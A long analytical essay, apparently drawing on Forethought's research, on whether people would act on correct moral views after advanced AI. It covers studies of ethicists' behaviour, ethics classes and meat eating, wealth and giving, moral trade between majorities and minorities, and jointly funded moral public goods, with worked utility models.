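Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combined 17 comparisons between professional ethicists, who think about right and wrong for a living, and other philosophers. They checked voting records, counted the cups that audiences left behind at conferences, looked up which speakers had paid the registration fee, and sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. Across about 18,000 observations, ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 20.8% of the time and other philosophers 21.1%.

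Ethicists and other philosophers also differed little on most individual measures. Ethicists answered 62% of the emails and other philosophers 59%, and both groups voted about 1.1 times a year. Ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from university libraries, though the library records don't show who took them.

A survey of the same profession found that ethicists differed from professors outside philosophy much more in their views on eating meat than in whether they ate it. Among ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors.

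The evidence on charity is mixed. In a survey by Schwitzgebel and Rust, about 66% of ethicists reported giving away at least 3% of their income, compared with 42% of other philosophers and 63% of professors in other fields. Schwitzgebel and Rust also promised half of the people they surveyed that a reply would earn $10 for a charity of their choice. The promise raised the response rate from 59% to 67% among the other philosophers but left it at 59% among ethicists.

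A repeat of the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries again found that, on nearly every issue, ethicists behaved no better than other professors. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported acting on them. A survey in mainland China also found few differences, but only about 8% of the professors contacted replied.

These results are evidence against the idea that moral expertise makes people much better, but they can't show how reflection changes any one person. Ethicists chose their field, and they might have behaved worse without it. Many of the measures also concern minor courtesies, such as not leaving a cup behind, which may not predict whether someone would give up a fortune for a cause.

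### What an ethics class changes

Experiments on students can separate the effect of moral argument from the character of people who seek it out. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether an ordinary class changed what students bought for lunch. Beforehand, Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change because of his work on ethicists, while Cokelet and Singer expected a substantial one.

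Some students at the University of California, Riverside read an article against eating meat from factory farms and discussed it for 50 minutes. Others did the same with an article on charity. The researchers then matched 13,642 campus food receipts to 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

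Schwitzgebel had been wrong, at least about students. The effect seemed to last at least several weeks, and it came from many students cutting back a little rather than a few becoming vegetarians. But the researchers could assign students to groups only partly at random. Every teaching assistant who led a discussion on meat was also a vegetarian, so students may have followed the assistants' example rather than the argument.

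The same team dealt with this second problem in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), where most of the teaching assistants ate meat. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42% among 113 students who took the class, and didn't fall in a comparison group of 226. The decline was similar whether or not the assistant was a vegetarian.

Half of the classes also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Students' opinions shifted by about the same amount with or without the film, but it may have affected what they ate. Meat purchases fell from 51% to 37% in the classes that saw it and from 50% to 47% in those that didn't, and the smaller fall could easily be chance. With so few students, the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if argument changes people's beliefs and something more emotional is needed to change their behavior.

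Even after the class, belief and behaviour matched poorly. Students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical still bought meat in 35% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% for those who didn't agree. The change may also fade. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a trial by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante in which economics students heard about meat's effects on health and the climate. Their meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly the old level by the end of the year.

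The result for the charity group in the 2020 experiment was less encouraging. Those students read Peter Singer's argument that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a life, and afterwards they were slightly less inclined to give up expensive luxuries than the students who had discussed meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the argument may have backfired, or that it had made students realise how much they would have to give up. Either explanation gives some reason to doubt that people would act on the correct moral view if it is very demanding.

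What students eat for lunch may be an unfairly hard test, though, because a student who wants to avoid meat has to resist it every day, whereas someone who decides what to do with a distant galaxy might only have to instruct an AI system once. People may be better at keeping one definite commitment than at changing a habit. In the 2023 experiment, the teaching assistants invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Of the students who later reported having pledged, about three-quarters said they had kept it.

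One possible explanation for why students changed and ethicists apparently hadn't is that the ethicists had already made whatever changes they were going to make when they were students themselves. Another is that people mostly behave like their peers, and a class can change students' impression of what their peers do, while ethicists already know how their colleagues live. If conformity is this strong, it would help WAM-convergence once most people held the correct view, but it would hurt partial AM-convergence, because the minority would have to behave differently from everyone around it.

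### Would wealth make people generous?

Greater wealth, as well as argument, may lead people to act on what they learn is best. Forethought expects society's decision-makers after advanced AI arrives to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. As people get richer, their desire to spend more on themselves tends to fade faster than their desire to spend more on others, so anyone who cares even a little about others is likely to give away a growing share of their money.

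Economists can represent such a person with a quasilinear utility function, in which one good has diminishing returns and the other has linear returns. Suppose that someone spends x dollars on himself and y dollars on others, and that his satisfaction is

U = √x + 0.001y.

He cares very little about others. When he has spent $10,000 on himself, another dollar on himself adds 0.005 to U, five times as much as a dollar given away. But after he has spent x dollars on himself, the next one adds only 1/(2√x), which falls as x rises, while a dollar given away always adds 0.001. The two are equal when √x = 500, or x = 250,000. So he spends his first $250,000 on himself and gives away the rest.

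| Wealth | Spent on himself | Given away | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $1 million | $250,000 | $750,000 | 75% |
| $100 million | $250,000 | $99.75 million | 99.75% |
| $1 billion | $250,000 | $999.75 million | 99.975% |

If he is rich enough, the strength of his concern hardly affects the share of his money he gives away. If he cared a tenth as much about others, he would keep $25 million, so he would still give away 97.5% of a $1 billion fortune. He would start giving sooner if other people agreed to contribute whenever he did, since each of his dollars would then achieve more.

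But y in the formula doesn't have to be charity. If he cares nothing for others and y is what he spends on collecting galaxies, he still keeps $250,000 for ordinary comforts and spends the other 99.975% of his billion on them.

Suppose he has both desires, and that a dollar adds 0.001 to U when he gives it away and 0.0011 when he spends it on galaxies. He will give nothing away, however rich he becomes. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on whichever desire has the most slowly diminishing returns, whether or not it is altruistic. If several desires have linear returns, people spend only on the strongest of them.

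Rivalry is a more ordinary motive than galaxy collecting, and it could work in the same way. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galactic-scale art installations than a rival has. If the rival wants to have more too, neither will ever have enough. Technology could also create new things for selfish people to want, such as thousands of additional years of bliss.

But many altruistic desires can be fully satisfied. Once poverty has ended, someone who wanted to end it has no reason to spend more on that goal. And a linear desire to help others may rest on a mistake about what helps them. For example, a believer who spends 99.975% of a fortune spreading a false religion is being very generous but is wrong about what would help people.

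### What the rich do now

Today's billionaires give away a small share of their wealth, though we would expect them to give away most of it if wealth reliably made people altruistic. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. MacAskill notes that billionaires give barely a larger share of their wealth than middle-class people do, despite having thousands of times as much.

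Forethought's estimate is rough. It starts from a figure of $190 billion for what everyone with more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so Forethought attributes about a quarter of the giving to them. This assumes that billionaires give the same share of their wealth as the rest of the group, so the estimate can't show whether richer people in this group give a larger share. As a partial check, the 50 biggest donors in the United States gave about $16 billion in 2024, but some of them weren't billionaires.

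Measuring giving as a share of income can also understate billionaires' altruism, because they probably reinvest most of their income. Forethought guesses that philanthropy makes up 20–50% of what they spend. Some may be saving to give later or at death, and would look ungenerous in any single year. Counting every charitable donation as altruism, however, overstates it, since some donors mainly want their name on a building.

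Even an accurate figure of 6% would be weak evidence about people who are a million times richer, because today's billionaires may not yet be rich enough to want to give more. Suppose the man in the example cared so little about others that a dollar given away added only 0.00001 to U. He would keep his first $2.5 billion, so he would give away nothing if he had $1 billion, but more than 99.999% if he had a million times as much.

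They may equally have desires that no amount of money would satisfy, such as for power or a higher rank among billionaires, and we can't tell from their present behaviour which explanation is right. Forethought expects people to spend a larger share of resources altruistically, but it sees no strong reason to think that most resources will go to altruistic ends, or that altruists will agree on the right ones. That seems correct. Abundance is a good reason to expect people to give a great deal in absolute terms, but a near-best future may depend on the share they give.

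### Is wanting to do good a fetish?

WAM-convergence needs the *de dicto* motive that many philosophers call fetishistic. *What is moral fetishism?* (Lerm 2024) traces the charge to Michael Smith, who used it to attack externalism.

Smith observed that when good, strong-willed people change their minds about what is right, their motives reliably change too. Suppose a woman who gives to a local theatre becomes convinced that she should give to a hospital abroad, and soon wants to. An internalist can say that her new judgment produced a new concern for the patients. An externalist needs something else to connect the judgment with the motive, and Smith thought the only candidate was a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that is. But then she would care about the patients only because helping them happened to be right. Smith thought good people care about the patients themselves, and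 he called caring only about rightness a fetish.

The objection has been influential. Immanuel Kant held that an action deserves moral praise when a person does it because it is right. According to Lerm, Kant's view has recently been replaced by the rival view that a person should act for the reasons that make the action right, such as the patients' pain.

One answer is that people can have both motives. A mother can love her son for his own sake and also want to know whether she is raising him badly. The second desire helps her notice when her love has led her to make mistakes. Smith's complaint applies best to someone who has only the abstract desire, which hardly anyone does.

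Forethought instead replies that people need to aim at a narrow target to hit it, whether or not their motive is admirable. This doesn't refute Smith, because he was describing a good person and Forethought is asking what would produce a good future.

A defender of Smith could say that the future needs only people whose concerns change when their moral judgments do, and that Smith's good person is like that without any *de dicto* motive. This is a fair point about people who already have the right answer, but someone has to look for it first. The woman who gives to the theatre would switch to the hospital if she heard the argument, but if she cares only about the theatre, she has no reason to ask whether there is a better use for her money. Someone with the *de dicto* motive has a reason to ask, and that matters most when nobody yet holds the correct view.

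Few people seem to be motivated to do what is best because it is best. Forethought observes that people don't generally act as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality or especially interested in finding out what is best. They want more of the things they like, including their own power, and advice and wealth would help them get those things. If only a few people ever want to do what is best for its own sake, the outcome will depend on how much those few can get from everyone else.

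## How much can a minority secure by trading with others?

If the target is narrow, Forethought thinks the most likely way to reach a near-best future is for a minority who hold and act on the correct moral view to trade with everyone else. But it expects this to work only under the right conditions.

A moral trade is an exchange that at least one party makes because it improves the world by that party's moral view. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea its first detailed treatment in *Moral Trade* (2015), where he defined it slightly differently, as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

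### Exchanges between people who disagree

In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Neither changes the other's mind, but Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul loses a little convenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to the cause he cares about. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum.

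People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam. This can work even if each believes their own side spends money twice as effectively. Rebecca would then think the two political gifts had the same net effect as giving $500 to gun rights. She should prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for gun rights.

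Larger moral trades already happen. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) describes a 1987 deal in which the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. More than 140 similar swaps have followed. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped Ralph Nader's supporters in swing states swap votes with Al Gore's supporters in safe states. The swaps gave Gore votes where they could decide the result, without lowering the national total Nader needed to qualify for federal funding.

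Nobody freely accepts a deal they consider worse than no deal, so a minority needs something to offer. Often several deals would benefit both sides, and they have to bargain over which to choose. If each available deal favours only one side, Ord suggests that they toss a coin between two of them, or that the winner compensates the loser, perhaps by giving to the loser's favourite charity.

Trade improves the world only by the standards of the people trading. Ord accepts that it could make the world worse by the correct moral view, but he thinks this unlikely because people's views probably cluster near the truth. That is less reassuring if near-best futures are a narrow target, since people could act on a view close to the truth and still miss most achievable value. So we can rely on trade to produce a near-best future only if some of the traders hold the correct view, as partial AM-convergence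 assumes.

### Trust

Ord says the main practical difficulty is trust. Victoria can't see what Paul eats, so she has to trust that he is keeping his promise. Friends can take each other's word. Strangers can ask for receipts, end the deal if they catch the other side cheating, or deposit money that they lose if they break the agreement.

Victoria also has to trust that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway. This is harder, because Paul has a reason to hide any such plans and may not know what he would have done. Contracts don't help, and a longer deal makes the problem worse. Trade can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord thinks this could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas but is unlikely to make it harmful overall, since people would stop making offers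 they believed did more harm than good.

A trader's moral theory can also make them harder to trust. If nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it wouldn't damage anyone's reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that a person should break a burdensome promise once the other side has delivered. Someone who thinks breaking promises is wrong in itself is a safer partner. This could hurt a minority of total utilitarians, who would have much to gain from trade but would need another way to show they can be trusted.

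Most people seem open to moral trade in principle. Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans in 2024. He asked them to imagine having $100 for a political cause and meeting someone who planned to give $100 to the opposing one. He then asked if they would agree that both of them should give the money to a neutral cause instead, such as a children's hospital. In his first survey, 86% accepted when the causes were political parties and 73% when they were campaigns for and against abortion rights. In his second, held in the last days of the presidential campaign, 83% of Democrats and Republicans accepted, including 88% of moderate partisans and 78% of strong ones.

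Pelc also asked people in the first survey for their main reason to hesitate. A quarter said they didn't trust the other person to keep the deal. Almost as many had a moral objection, either to making deals over beliefs at all or to betraying their own. People became less willing after reading that members of Congress trade votes, though Pelc had expected the opposite. The money was imaginary and the neutral causes were easy to like, so the surveys show only that most Americans don't find moral trade unthinkable.

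### What makes trade possible

Much of today's trade happens because people disagree about facts. An investor may sell a share because she expects its price to fall, while the buyer expects it to rise. Forethought expects such disagreements to shrink as people get better advice from AI systems, but several other reasons to trade would remain.

People may want different kinds of resources. Some might want rocky planets to live on, while others might want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some may treasure our own solar system, while others may value a distant galaxy just as much. Those who want to help people alive today need resources soon, but others can wait. People may also differ in their attitude to risk. Even a very advanced civilization might be unable to tell whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy, so a claim to that galaxy would be a gamble. Some people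 would gladly keep the claim, and others would sell it.

A difference in attitudes to risk can be worth a lot. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or only 1. Suppose each country values resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase adds the same value. The gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, because going from 1 unit to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 10,000. Both countries would much prefer an agreement that gave them 5,000 each.

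Someone with linear preferences would value that gamble at about 5,000 units. They could offer a cautious owner 1,000 guaranteed units for it, and both would be better off. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) therefore predicts that people with diminishing preferences will trade away most of their resources to people with linear ones. These trades would help an altruistic minority with linear preferences, but they would help someone who collected galaxies just as much.

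People have to make these deals before they know how the gamble will turn out, just as they have to insure a house before it burns down. People could also trade on uncertainty about ethics. Suppose Ava would be strongly moved to do good if moral realism were true, while Ben's moral motives don't depend on whether it is. They could agree that Ben would pay Ava if an AI system they both trusted concluded that realism was true, and that Ava would pay Ben if it concluded that realism was false. Ava would then have more resources in the situation where she cared most about using them well.

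### A majority content with one galaxy

The gains from trade are largest when one side is easy to satisfy. Suppose people who want a common-sense utopia hold 99% of power and would be content with the Milky Way. Total utilitarians hold the other 1%, and they value each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach equally. If each group took its share of every galaxy, the utilitarians would achieve 1% of the value they could hope for.

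But the utilitarians could offer their 1% of the Milky Way, which is at least a billion stars, in exchange for the majority's share of everything else. The majority would then have all of the one galaxy it wanted, and the utilitarians would have the other 19,999,999,999 galaxies. By each group's standards, the future would be almost as good as it could be.

The majority could want much more than this. Even if it insisted on a million galaxies, 99.995% of the galaxies would be left for the minority. The minority could also be much smaller, but it would then have less to offer, since a group with a millionth of all power would start with only about a hundred thousand stars in the Milky Way. The majority would lose nothing it wanted by accepting that group's offer, but it would also have little to lose by holding out for better terms.

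This result also requires the majority not to mind what happens in the other galaxies. Pelc's account of moral beliefs suggests that this is a demanding condition. He argues that people with a moral belief typically want others to share it and act on it. He contrasts them with two colleagues, one Jewish and one Christian, who swap shifts so each can observe their own holy days. Neither wants to change how the other worships. A majority content with the Milky Way and indifferent to the other galaxies would be like these colleagues. But if the majority thought it obscene to fill galaxies with blissful digital minds, or wanted the stars left untouched, it would demand something in return for every galaxy it gave up.

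### When both sides want as much as possible

Now suppose the majority has linear preferences too. It wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with works of art, and the minority wants as much happiness as possible. Digital workers build the art. Without trade, the majority achieves 99% of its maximum and the minority achieves 1%. If all galaxies are alike, the minority can't gain by exchanging some for others, because a galaxy is worth the same to the majority wherever it is.

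The minority can still gain if there is a hybrid good, a single use of resources that scores well on both value systems. Suppose one way of making the art keeps the workers very happy but slows them down slightly. For each galaxy, this method produces 99.5% as much value for the majority as the fastest method, and 30% as much value for the minority as using the galaxy only for happiness.

The majority won't accept even a small loss for nothing, so the minority gives it half of its own resources, or 0.5% of the total. The majority now has 99.5% of all resources and uses the slower method everywhere. As shares of their maximum, the two sides achieve:

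Majority: 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.990

Minority: 0.995 × 0.30 + 0.005 ≈ 0.304

The majority does as well as before, and the minority rises from 1% to about 30%. If the minority holds the correct moral view, this trade makes the future about thirty times as good as it would have been, but still not near-best. The future would be near-best only if the hybrid good were worth about half as much to the minority as the best use of the same resources.

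The result depends heavily on how much the majority gives up for the hybrid good. The table shows the most the minority could achieve if the good were always worth 30% to it and the majority only broke even.

| Value the hybrid good keeps for the majority | Most the minority can achieve |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 30% |
| 95% | 6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 70% or less | 1% (no trade) |

If the slower method keeps 90% of the value for the majority, the majority loses a tenth of a galaxy's value for each galaxy it converts. Even if the minority gave up all its resources, 1% of the total, it could compensate the majority for converting only 10% of all resources. It would get 30% of the possible value from those and nothing from the rest. When the good keeps 70% or less for the majority, the minority does at least as well by using its resources itself. In general, a hybrid good is worth trading for only if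 the percentages of value it gives the majority and the minority add up to more than 100.

Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might agree to create beings who are very blissful and very wise. But Forethought thinks large gains are especially unlikely when most prevailing views are linear, because each view's best use of resources may be very specific. Happy workers may also be much less valuable than the best experiences the same resources could create. If they were worth 1% as much instead of 30%, the trade would raise the minority only from 1% to about 1.5%.

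If two parties have linear preferences and equal resources, even a perfect hybrid good can at most double what each achieves, because each already achieves half of its maximum without trade. A 1% minority could in principle gain a hundredfold, but only because it starts with so little. For everyone to gain that much, there would have to be a hundred equal parties and one use of resources that was nearly the best by all hundred standards. Forethought doubts that such a use would usually exist, and so looks for larger gains in moral public goods, which many people value at least a little.

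Groups with similar aims may have less to trade than groups with very different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Claudia could agree to build a temple in a protected forest. Annie and Bob couldn't share the temple, because each believes that worshipping the other's deity is worthless.

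So a minority with the correct view might struggle to trade with the people whose views are closest to its own. Two groups of hedonists who disagreed about which experience was best would want the same computers for different purposes. Pelc makes a related point about politics. A vegetarian can easily trade with a campaigner for open-source software, since each hardly minds conceding on the other's cause. As more issues line up with party loyalty, people have fewer causes on which they hardly mind conceding.

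### Obstacles AI could remove

Many moral trades don't happen today because they are too much trouble to arrange. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge was meant to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. Ord reports that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 when the founder asked for legal advice. According to Pelc, the commission eventually approved the plan, but the project never raised the roughly $2 million it needed, mostly for a system to take card payments. Forethought expects AI representatives to make the trouble of arranging a trade tiny compared with the gains, and to find deals that nobody would have thought of.

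Forethought also expects superintelligent AI to make iron-clad contracts possible. The parties might agree on an AI system to judge whether each had kept its promises, or design one to enforce the terms even against its builders. AI inspectors could check that a rival was complying without revealing the rival's other secrets. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes institutions enforced by advanced AI as fairly likely within our lifetimes.

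Some deals would still be hard to enforce. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that courts often won't enforce contracts over future income. People also can't deposit wealth they don't yet have. Great powers have no higher authority to appeal to, and if one became confident that it could take nearly everything by breaking an agreement, the threat of sanctions wouldn't stop it. Forethought suggests that rival powers could grow at the same pace, so that each could always retaliate before the other got too far ahead, but warns that this balance might be fragile.

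Distance is another obstacle to trade. In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, summarised on Forethought's *Our research* page, Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor argue that no central authority could punish a broken promise across millions of light-years. They think long-distance moral trade would be impossible without some way to enforce agreements. They propose that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI system powerful enough to enforce a narrow set of rules wherever it settles. The drawbacks would include pervasive surveillance and the danger that identical enforcers would all fail in the same way.

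This problem is much more serious for the trade in hybrid goods than for the swap of galaxies, because a majority that promises to keep its workers happy has to go on doing so in billions of galaxies, long after it has received its payment. In the swap, the majority only has to stay away from the distant galaxies it gave up.

AI would help less with working out what people would have done anyway. A good enough model of Paul might predict whether he was about to give up meat. But people who can redesign their own minds could also change their values to get a better deal. They might sincerely come to care about something so that others would pay them to give it up, and anyone inspecting their current values would find nothing false.

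Better contracts would not satisfy people who object to the trade itself. *The Morality of Market Exchanges* discusses paid organ donation and surrogacy, which many people oppose on moral grounds even though they are voluntary and can benefit both sides. If people saw deals over the future of the galaxies the same way, they might refuse trades that would improve the world by their own standards.

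### What the majority must be like

A minority with linear preferences has the best prospects if the majority wants only a small part of what is available and doesn't mind what happens to the rest. If the majority also has linear preferences, its aims must allow for a hybrid good that requires almost no sacrifice from the majority and that the minority values highly. Either way, the majority has to respect the minority's property, be willing to make deals over moral questions, and keep those deals. If the correct moral view is itself easy to satisfy, the minority may hardly need the majority's help, since even 1% of the galaxies would be 200 million.

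The majority may be easier to satisfy if the bargaining happens early. Linear preferences over galaxies are rare today, and altruists are unusually likely to have them. If people made a deal now, many might settle for a guarantee of a long and comfortable life for themselves and those they love. Once the majority were much richer, the minority would have to compete with whichever of the majority's desires were hardest to satisfy. Forethought thinks AI-assisted reflection could also make linear preferences much more common.

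This is a reason for the minority to bargain early, while most people would still sell distant galaxies for little. But the minority might not yet know what is best, and a permanent deal could commit it to the wrong aim. Forethought suggests limiting the share of future resources that anyone can stake on such deals, and letting people cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when made. With such limits, a minority could buy some claims early and keep the rest of its resources until it knew what to use them for.

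## Could people jointly fund what they all value a little?

When everyone wants as much as possible, trade through hybrid goods usually gains them little. Forethought expects larger gains from moral public goods, which are things many people want for moral reasons, no matter who pays for them. Examples include poverty relief and the end of factory farming.

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as civilizations of happy people. Each person values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good, so if she decides alone, she chooses the simulations. But if everyone agrees to switch, she gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good. Each of those galaxies is worth a thousandth as much to her as the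 one she gave up, so she ends up a thousand times better off by her own standards.

The people in this example only have to value the good slightly and be able to make a binding agreement. They don't have to become less selfish or, as WAM-convergence requires, put the good ahead of their other aims.

### Nobles and peasants

The economist Milton Friedman described the problem in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the earliest source Forethought knows of. He wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, and that he benefited just as much when someone else paid to relieve it. People might therefore be willing to help the poor only if everyone else did. Friedman thought that public pressure could solve this problem in a small community but that doing so would be difficult in a large, impersonal one.

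Christiano (2020) named the idea in *Moral public goods* and gave a numerical example. A kingdom has a thousand nobles and a million peasants, and each noble is 10,000 times as rich as each peasant. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a 1% raise does everyone the same amount of good. Each noble cares as much about his own welfare as about the welfare of all the peasants combined.

A dollar therefore does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. But a noble cares about each peasant's welfare only a millionth as much as his own, so giving a dollar away is worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, and no noble gives anything. If a tax takes a dollar from every noble, however, the peasants receive $1,000. That is worth ten times as much to each noble as the dollar he lost, so all the nobles would vote for the tax.

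Christiano says the nobles would support a tax rate as high as 90%. With these numbers, that is roughly the highest rate they would prefer to no tax. They would most like a rate of about 45%, which leaves the nobles as a group with the same total income as the peasants. This fits Christiano's conclusion that the argument supports redistributing something like half of income, not 99%.

One reader of *Moral public goods* objected that these nobles are just charitable enough to support redistribution but not charitable enough to give. That range is wider than it sounds. It spans a factor equal to the number of people who would share the cost, so in a society of billions it would be enormous. In this example, a noble could care ten times less about the peasants and still break even on the tax, or nearly a hundred times more and still give nothing by himself.

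The example also changes what we can infer from how little billionaires give, because a billionaire might give nothing to a cause and still gladly vote for a tax on all billionaires to fund it.

### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought applies the idea to a population of 10 billion people with $100 trillion between them. Each person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

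Here x is what she spends on ordinary comforts, y is what she spends on a private good such as simulations of herself, and g is the total everyone spends on the shared good. She values a dollar spent on the private good 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

Suppose first that a sole ruler owns everything. When he has spent x dollars on comforts, another dollar of them adds 1/(2√x) to his satisfaction, which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. After that, a dollar of simulations adds more, so he spends $400 on comforts and the rest on simulations. He buys none of the shared good, because a dollar of it adds only 0.000000000005.

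If the money is divided equally, each person has $10,000. Without coordination, each reasons as the ruler did and spends $400 on comforts and $9,600 on simulations.

Now suppose they can agree that each will contribute a dollar whenever all the others do. Each dollar a person contributes then means $10 billion in total for the shared good, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to her satisfaction. That is twice what a dollar of simulations adds, so nobody buys simulations. People buy comforts only until the satisfaction from another dollar, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.05, at x = 100. Each person therefore spends $100 on comforts and contributes $9,900.

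| | Comforts | Private goods | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's satisfaction from 260 to 505. The gain is much smaller than in the galaxy example because the population is only twice the 5 billion needed to make the shared good worth funding. With slightly fewer than 5 billion people, even perfect coordination would produce none of the shared good.

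Forethought thinks people could plausibly value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and less plausibly a few billion times. It therefore favours spreading power among thousands, millions or even billions of people, as long as they can coordinate. These ratios are guesses about people who don't exist yet. But if the population is well above the threshold, the exact strength of people's concern hardly affects how much they give. Someone who already gives all but $100 to the shared good would give at most that $100 more if she cared about it a hundred times as much.

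### Preferences that change the result

In the model, preferences for both the private good and the shared good are linear. Forethought also checked other kinds of preference and found that coordination never reduced spending on the shared good, but spreading power sometimes did. The table shows the share of all resources that goes to the shared good in an example of each kind.

| Preferences | Sole ruler | Many people, no coordination | Many people, coordinated |
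|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in the model | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Diminishing for both goods | 1% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| Private wants with a satiation point | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| Fixed budget shares | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the example of diminishing preferences, a person's satisfaction is √x + 0.1√g, where x now covers everything she buys for herself and g is total spending on the shared good. A sole ruler has so much that more private spending barely helps him, so he puts about 1% of his wealth into the shared good. If 10,000 people split the same wealth, each has far less and still gains a lot from private spending. Without coordination, they together spend about a ten-thousandth of what the ruler did on the shared good. Dividing power among people who can't coordinate may therefore be worse than leaving it with one person.

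If people want only a limited amount for themselves, a sole ruler can spend more on a shared good than a group would, even if the group can coordinate. Suppose 100 people share 1,000 units of resources. Each wants exactly one unit for herself, and values a unit of the shared good a thousandth as much. A sole ruler would keep one unit and spend 999 on the shared good, while the 100 people would keep one each and spend 900. Coordination wouldn't persuade them to give up their last units, because the 100 units this would add to the shared good would be worth only a tenth as much to each person as the unit she gave up. If they valued the shared good more than ten times as much, they would agree to contribute all 1,000 units.

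People with fixed budget shares spend, say, 10% of their money on the shared good whatever it costs, so they don't spend more when coordination makes it vastly cheaper for each contributor. Forethought thinks most people today behave this way, since donors who learn that some charities are far more effective than others very rarely start giving a much larger share of their income.

If people stay like that, jointly funding moral public goods will add little to what they would have given anyway. But someone with fixed shares cares about being a contributor, which is strictly a private good, rather than about how much of the public good exists. People who care about the result should give more when each dollar achieves more. Reflection or AI advice might make that kind of concern more common, though nobody knows whether it will.

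### Why people would refuse to pay

In the coordinated population, everyone would prefer that the others paid, which economists call free-riding. Suppose one person keeps her $10,000 while the rest contribute. The shared fund loses $9,900 out of $99 trillion, too little for her to notice, and she buys comforts and simulations for herself. Her satisfaction rises from 505 to about 755. Everyone else has the same reason to keep their money, and if they all do, each person's satisfaction falls back to 260.

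Sellers can sometimes prevent free riding by excluding those who don't pay. Harbour fees may once have funded lighthouses, for example, because ships that wanted the full benefit had to enter the harbour. But if poverty ends, nobody can stop people who didn't contribute from being glad about it.

An assurance contract is a more promising solution. Each signer has to pay only if enough other people sign. If the contract requires everyone who values the good to sign, nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal cancels the deal. But that also means one stubborn or confused person in 10 billion could wreck it.

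A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign would survive some refusals. But signing helps a person only if her signature is decisive, so each can hope that the others will reach 90% without her. Forethought modelled a group of 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good as much as one cent spent on themselves. If the contract succeeds, each signer pays $1 and gets a benefit worth $9. Yet when each person's choice is the best response to the others' choices, each signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only a third of the time.

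The problem can be much worse in a large population. Suppose 100 million people each value the shared good at 0.001% of private spending. If the contract succeeded, each would pay $1 and get a benefit worth $900 to them. But even if everyone else signs with a probability of exactly 90%, the chance that one more signature is decisive is only about 1 in 7,500. Signing is therefore worth about 12 cents to each person, but it costs about 50 cents on average, because a signer would have to pay the dollar roughly half the time. Forethought calculates that the contract would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. If people valued the shared good a hundred times as much, the contract would succeed 99% of the time, so voluntary contracts can work, but only when the gains are enormous.

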